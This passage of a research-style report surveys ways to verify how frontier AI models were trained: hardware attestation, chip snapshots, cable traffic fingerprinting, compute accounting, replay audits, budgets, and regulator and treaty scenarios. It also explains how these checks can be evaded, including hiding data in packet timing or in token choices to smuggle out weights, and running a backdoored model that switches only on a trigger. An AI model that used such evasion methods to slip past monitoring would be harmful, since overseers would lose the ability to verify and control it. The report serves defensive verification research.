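More seriously, people with physical access to a machine can defeat the seal. SecurityWeek covered October 2025 research that broke attestation on the latest Intel and AMD processors and, through them, on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a similar finding from September 2026.

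A cloud customer may accept this risk because, as Allen and colleagues explain, it already has to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. In an audit, however, the trainer under suspicion may own the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch for the computers it guards, so that nobody can pass off a machine elsewhere as one of them. That would help if an independent company hosted the training, but not if the trainer vouched for itself. The auditor has to trust both the chipmaker and whoever controls the building.

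### Snapshots of the chips' memory

Attesting to one run does not rule out another on different chips. Shavit proposed in 2023 that built-in software on every AI chip should occasionally pause the chip at random, copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage and save a hash of them. The owner would later have to produce a training record that accounts for each hash. Training a second model in secret would leave hashes that match no declared run.

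Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to make sure that the owner had not hidden hashes or disabled the software. If a run uses a share q of the owner's chips for T days, each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors examine s chips, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))ˢ

An owner with 100,000 chips might use 3,800 of them for a secret 30-day run, with one snapshot per chip every ten days. Each inspected chip has a 3.8 per cent chance of having taken part in the run and, if it did, a 95 per cent chance of holding a snapshot of it. Inspecting 63 chips that month gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

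The method is much less likely to catch a small alteration. A one-day fine-tuning run on eight of those chips would produce at least one snapshot about 55 per cent of the time. If the owner had disabled the software on those eight, the inspectors would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of checking any of them that month. Shavit says that the system doesn't cover small-scale training. It also misses older chips that lack the necessary security features. Nobody has found a reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt.

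The auditor must trust both the chipmaker, which writes and signs the software, and the register of who owns which chips. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's defences, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can see. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the approach as needing research and development.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

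*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables between a data centre and the outside world instead of the chips. The aim is to stop the results of secret training from getting out, not to prevent the training itself.

A device on each cable would hash everything that passes and send the hashes to the auditor. The auditor could later pick any hash, and the trainer would have to supply the original data and, in a secure facility, rerun the work that produced it. If 0.1 per cent of the traffic were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding some of it.

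A trainer could also hide messages in details that the hash does not account for, such as the timing of data packets or unused fields in their headers. The device therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the unused fields with random numbers. To generate these, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because glass splitters in the cables give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends.

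So far the design exists only on paper and in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. The storage looks affordable. For 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed, the researchers estimate at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year for the auditor and 1,260 petabytes of original data for the trainer. The trainer's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

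The model's own answers are the largest remaining leak. A replay with some tolerance can't establish exactly which token the model should have chosen, so each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

The auditor must trust the secure facility and the inspectors who confirm that the building has no other connection, such as a hidden radio. The design also doesn't limit what a trainer can smuggle in, which could include weights altered elsewhere. Replaying answers might reveal them, but a backdoored model can behave normally on almost every request. If one answer in a million differed, 3,200 checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one that did.

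### Accounting for chips and computing time

An auditor can also ask whether the trainer had enough spare computing time to train anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centres keep a register of what their chips do. The auditor checks the register, partly by rerunning samples of the work, and then works out how many chip-hours remain unexplained.

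For example, 20,000 chips provide 28.8 million chip-hours in 60 days. If the declared run took 24 million and the register accounts for another 4 million of tests, repairs and idle time, 800,000 are left. That is far too few to train a second model like Llama 3.1 405B, which MLCommons describes as taking 54 days on 16,000 chips, or about 20.7 million chip-hours. But fine-tuning on eight chips for a day takes only 192 chip-hours, too few to detect with this kind of accounting.

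The auditor also has to know about every chip. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, or servers around the world can locate the chips by timing their answers to signed messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to trust either the chips' security or the inspectors, and also the records of how many chips the factories made and sold.

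Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside it. The group could then serve customers and fine-tune a model, but it could not join a large training run. Employees may provide better evidence of a small secret run than any meter, and the two expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective.

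### From audited weights to served weights

Comparing hashes is enough to confirm that the served model is the audited one if someone can open the served file and it holds exactly the audited weights. But companies may serve a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits, and its hash will differ. The auditor then has to repeat the compression on the audited weights and compare the hash of the result with that of the served file.

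When the weights stay secret, a sealed server can hash them as it loads them and sign the hash for the customer. The auditor and the customer must again trust the chipmaker and whoever guards the machine. The customer also needs to know which machine they are connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a customer can check a genuine server and unknowingly connect to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

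Verifiable inference provides evidence from the computation itself. INTELLECT-2's fingerprints come from *TOPLOC* (2025), which detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. But checking a fingerprint requires the weights, so if the model is secret, the customer has to trust an auditor who has them.

In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for a full cryptographic proof, but one check is more likely to miss a false calculation. The attacks the researchers tried on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B failed. Their argument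 relies on the assumption that models that behave differently also have clearly different intermediate values, but a backdoored model may behave almost exactly like the audited one.

A provider could also run the audited model for ordinary requests and switch to an altered one only when the trigger appears. Every ordinary answer would pass even an exact check, and an auditor who tested a sample of answers would almost certainly miss the few false ones. To catch the switch, an auditor needs evidence with every answer. Sealed servers can supply it as long as nobody breaks the seal. Millisecond proofs are also fast enough to accompany every answer, but a single proof might not detect that an answer came from the altered model.

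## Auditing a frontier model with the evidence available

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model with 405 billion weights, and an auditor will want to confirm afterwards which data produced it. The run will process 16 trillion tokens in about a million steps, take 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, and cost $100 million. Because the model is dense, like Llama 3.1 405B, it is easier to audit than the mixture-of-experts models that many developers now train.

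### Before, during and after the run

Before training, the developer and the auditor agree on everything that affects the arithmetic, including the code, the software versions and the type of chip. The developer then publishes a hash of these settings and the dataset. A public random number that appears only after the hash is published determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

The parties also need a rule for handling mismatches between the training record and a replay. At the usual rate of silent chip faults, each hour of this run would contain between 0.2 and 1.6 errors on average. Once an error has changed the weights, every later hash in that hour will differ from the replay's. If two separate replays agree with each other but not with the record, the auditor knows where the original run diverged, but not why. A chip fault usually starts with a few values in one operation,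 while training on different data changes almost all the gradients. However, a small edit to the weights could look like a fault. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore recommends agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

During training, the developer hashes the weights, optimizer state and batch at every step, links the hashes in a chain and sends the latest one to the auditor every hour. The developer also keeps a full checkpoint from every hour. The auditor tracks how the developer uses its chips to see whether they have enough spare time for other training.

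Afterwards, the auditor replays 13 of the 1,296 hours, or 1 per cent, chosen using a new random number. In the cost model of Xia and colleagues, checking a single step means loading the last checkpoint before it and repeating every step from there, which here would average about 385 steps. The auditor may as well replay whole hours and compare every hash along the way.

The auditor also runs the memorization test on each day's data, searches the dataset and reads the training code. Baker and colleagues warn that a "training" program could overwrite the weights with finished ones hidden in the data. They suggest checking that the code has the structure of gradient descent, with an update rule that depends only on the gradients and takes fewer than 10,000 characters.

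The table shows how far researchers have tested each step.

| When | Step | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Publish a hash of the data and code | Standard cryptography, practical at any size |
| Before | Take the starting weights and data order from a public random number | Proposed; Scher and Thiergart expect verified random starting weights to take less than a year to develop |
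| During | Make the arithmetic repeatable | Slowdown measured with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs |
| During | Hash every step and keep checkpoints | A full pretraining run with 1 billion weights |
| During | Record the traffic between machines | Proposed |
| After | Replay segments exactly | 1 billion weights in pretraining, 14 billion in fine-tuning |
| After | Test for memorization of the declared data | 1 billion weights |
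| After | Account for spare chip time | Proposed |
| After | Replay reinforcement learning | Matching output probabilities with 35 billion weights; gradients not tested |
| After | Compare the served model's hash with the audited one's | Practical at any size if the auditor can open the file |

The largest model in the exact replay tests had about a twenty-ninth as many weights as this one, and researchers had only fine-tuned it.

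### The budget

The auditor in this example buys 256 GPUs and replays the 13 hours in a separate building. The staff estimate assumes ten people at $300,000 each.

| Item | Amount | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Whole run | $1.6 million to $8.2 million |
| Hashing | Every step | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Disks for checkpoints | 6,900 TB | €120,000 |
| Audit machines | 256 GPUs | $7.7 million |
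| Replay | 208,000 GPU-hours | 34 days on the audit machines |
| Memorization test | 0.1 per cent of the data | 4 to 5 days on the audit machines |
| Staff | Ten people for a year | $3 million |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the first two costs. The disk price follows from figures that Cankaya and colleagues give for a larger archive, and the GPU price of $30,000 comes from Baker and colleagues. The total is $13 million to $21 million for the first audit. Later audits could reuse the machines and would cost about $8 million less. These totals exclude the building, its guards, any traffic recorders and all training after pretraining.

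The estimate for repeatable arithmetic may also be too low. The auditor would divide the work among 256 chips instead of 16,000, and a similar change made the attempt to replay Pythia fail. The training program would have to produce identical gradients regardless of the number of chips. OPEN-1B's program did, but it was much slower as a result.

If the replay is exact, this budget gives the auditor a 92 per cent chance of catching 250 undeclared documents scattered through the run, but only a 1 per cent chance if the documents are all in the same batch.

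### A company that fears its own staff

A developer's internal audit team can already see the data, code and weights, so it doesn't need a separate facility. It could replay the 13 hours on the company's own chips for about $1 million. But an insider with administrator rights might alter both the model and the log. The team should send the hourly hashes to someone the insider can't influence, and have different people run the replay.

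Editing a stored checkpoint is probably easier for an insider than interfering with a training step. Whenever the run restarts after a crash, the training program can hash the checkpoint it loads and compare the result with the hash it logged when saving the file. This check takes almost no compute and catches every such edit, unless the insider has also altered the program.

If these checks pass, the team can reasonably conclude that nobody edited the stored files or tampered with a large part of the run. It can't rule out an edit during a single step, or poisoned data added before the developer hashed the dataset. This is still the easiest of the three audits, because the company as a whole wants it to succeed and an insider usually can't rewrite the entire record.

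### A regulator with legal powers

A national regulator can't assume the company is honest, but the law may let it demand the data and code, question employees and punish the destruction of records. The regulator may also be willing to trust the chipmaker and an independent company that hosts the machines.

The developer may still want to keep its weights secret, and the regulator may not want to reveal its tests. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running such audits inside an enclave. Before sending in any data, each side checks the chip's signed statement for itself. Each also supplies a new random number that the statement must include, so nobody can pass off an old statement as current.

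Its size makes this run hard to replay in an enclave. A machine with eight B200 GPUs has roughly 1.5 TB of GPU memory, less than a third of what the full training state needs. The published tests of sealed training used only one such machine. The regulator could instead check a few layers at a time, as AFTUNE does, or send inspectors to work at the developer's site.

Employees can reveal what the record leaves out. A company may be able to plan around a 1 per cent replay, but it can't be sure that everyone involved in a secret run will stay silent. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign statements that no banned work is under way. As American precedents, Scher cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Securities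 and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

With all this evidence, a regulator could say with some confidence that the declared data accounts for most of the training and that the company did no other training on a similar scale. It couldn't rule out a small backdoor or a day of secret fine-tuning on eight chips.

### A rival state

A rival state has to assume that the other government and all its companies are working together. It can't compel witnesses to testify, and it may suspect the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip. The rival would therefore want inspectors in the building and its own recorders on the cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model of their recorder to cost about as much as a small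 team of engineers for a few months.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that a secret cheat is easier to defend against than an open attacker, who can keep trying. A state that wants to seem compliant must avoid being caught even once. However, the paper concedes that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in private.

If every part of the system worked, the rival could conclude that the data centres it knew about had done no large undeclared training run. It would have much weaker grounds for concluding that nobody had altered the declared model. That weakness may be acceptable in a treaty that limits the amount of training, but not in one that depends on the model having no backdoors.

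### A facility that both sides control

The replay needs the complete weights and training data, which a state is unlikely to give a rival. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The rival supplies the computers and operates them in an inner room. The developer's side controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves. For the run described here, only 13 bits have to leave the cluster, one for whether each of the 13 segments passed, compared with 6.5 trillion bits for the weights.

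Choosing the chips is harder. The rival would like to use the same type as the developer to get an exact match, but those chips may contain a hidden function that makes a false replay pass. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its program to run on the rival's own chips. The rival could also simulate the suspect chips in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation, so it would work only for very small samples.

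*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which fast, untrusted machines repeat the training and much simpler machines hash and compare the results. Each side relies only on simple machines from its own suppliers, and the two sets check each other, so the design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. The paper is a working draft with an invitation for experts to find its mistakes.

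Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years to develop. They added that political will could partly make up for missing technology. For example, staff could live on site and have little contact with the outside world.

### What developers publish and have checked

The most complete public training records come from open research projects, and OPEN-1B's are the fullest. The data order and many checkpoints are public for both Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its code, data and experiment logs. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard for training runs that carry their certificates.

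Frontier developers often publish too little for outsiders to check their claims. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) examined 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of models from 12 developers. Outsiders could directly verify only about 13 of them (21 per cent) using the information released with the claims. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the materials used in them. Most claims about training data would be even harder to verify, because an auditor would need the data itself and often the checkpoints too.

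*Frontier AI Auditing* divides outside audits into four levels of assurance. A first-level audit takes a few weeks and costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test the model, read some internal documents and largely accept the company's written statements about training without checking them. As of January 2026, no outside audit had gone beyond this level. At the second level, auditors see some of the training data and samples of the logs, but could still miss an undisclosed training run.

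"Proof of training" appears only at the third level, which resembles the regulator's audit above. The paper described this level as infeasible at the time but said it might be ready in early 2027 if large investments began soon. Even then, according to the paper, a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high. The fourth level is meant for treaties between rivals and includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. The paper estimates that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, which is in line with the staff costs above but well below the whole budget.

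### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation for regulators. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. Neither law requires checkpoints, a data order or any other record that an auditor could replay.

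The EU also applies stricter rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. The run described here would use nearly four times that amount. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that regulators rely on developers to report this figure. An American executive order, revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also relied on self-reporting. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical tool existed for checking a developer's claims about a training run.

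A summary can still help an auditor. If a developer states in a public summary that it used no medical records, and an investigator later finds some in the dataset, the summary is evidence that the developer made a false statement. But someone has to obtain the real dataset first.

### How much weight treaty designers give to training records

Baker and colleagues combine replay with power meters and other sensors. Replay confirms the declared work, and the sensors show whether the chips did much else. The combination would also make forgery harder, because even a developer with the resources to compute a fake record would have no unexplained chip time in which to do it.

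Scher and Thiergart estimate that replaying parts of a run could be ready in one to five years. But they say it is unclear which checks would be enough to rule out forged records, and they doubt that an auditor could ever be sure that a training record is the only one that could have produced the observed weights. They also expect states to be able to get around all the hardware-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much earlier, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

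The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) relies mainly on controlling the chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the run described here, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

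*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include replay. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring known chips is manageable, partly because inspectors can always cut the power, but they are much less confident about finding hidden chips. Public sources link 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work.

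They conclude that inspectors can't rule out a facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding it. The run described here used 16,000 accelerators, so a state might train a second model of the same size at a hidden site, and even a perfect record of the declared run would not reveal it.
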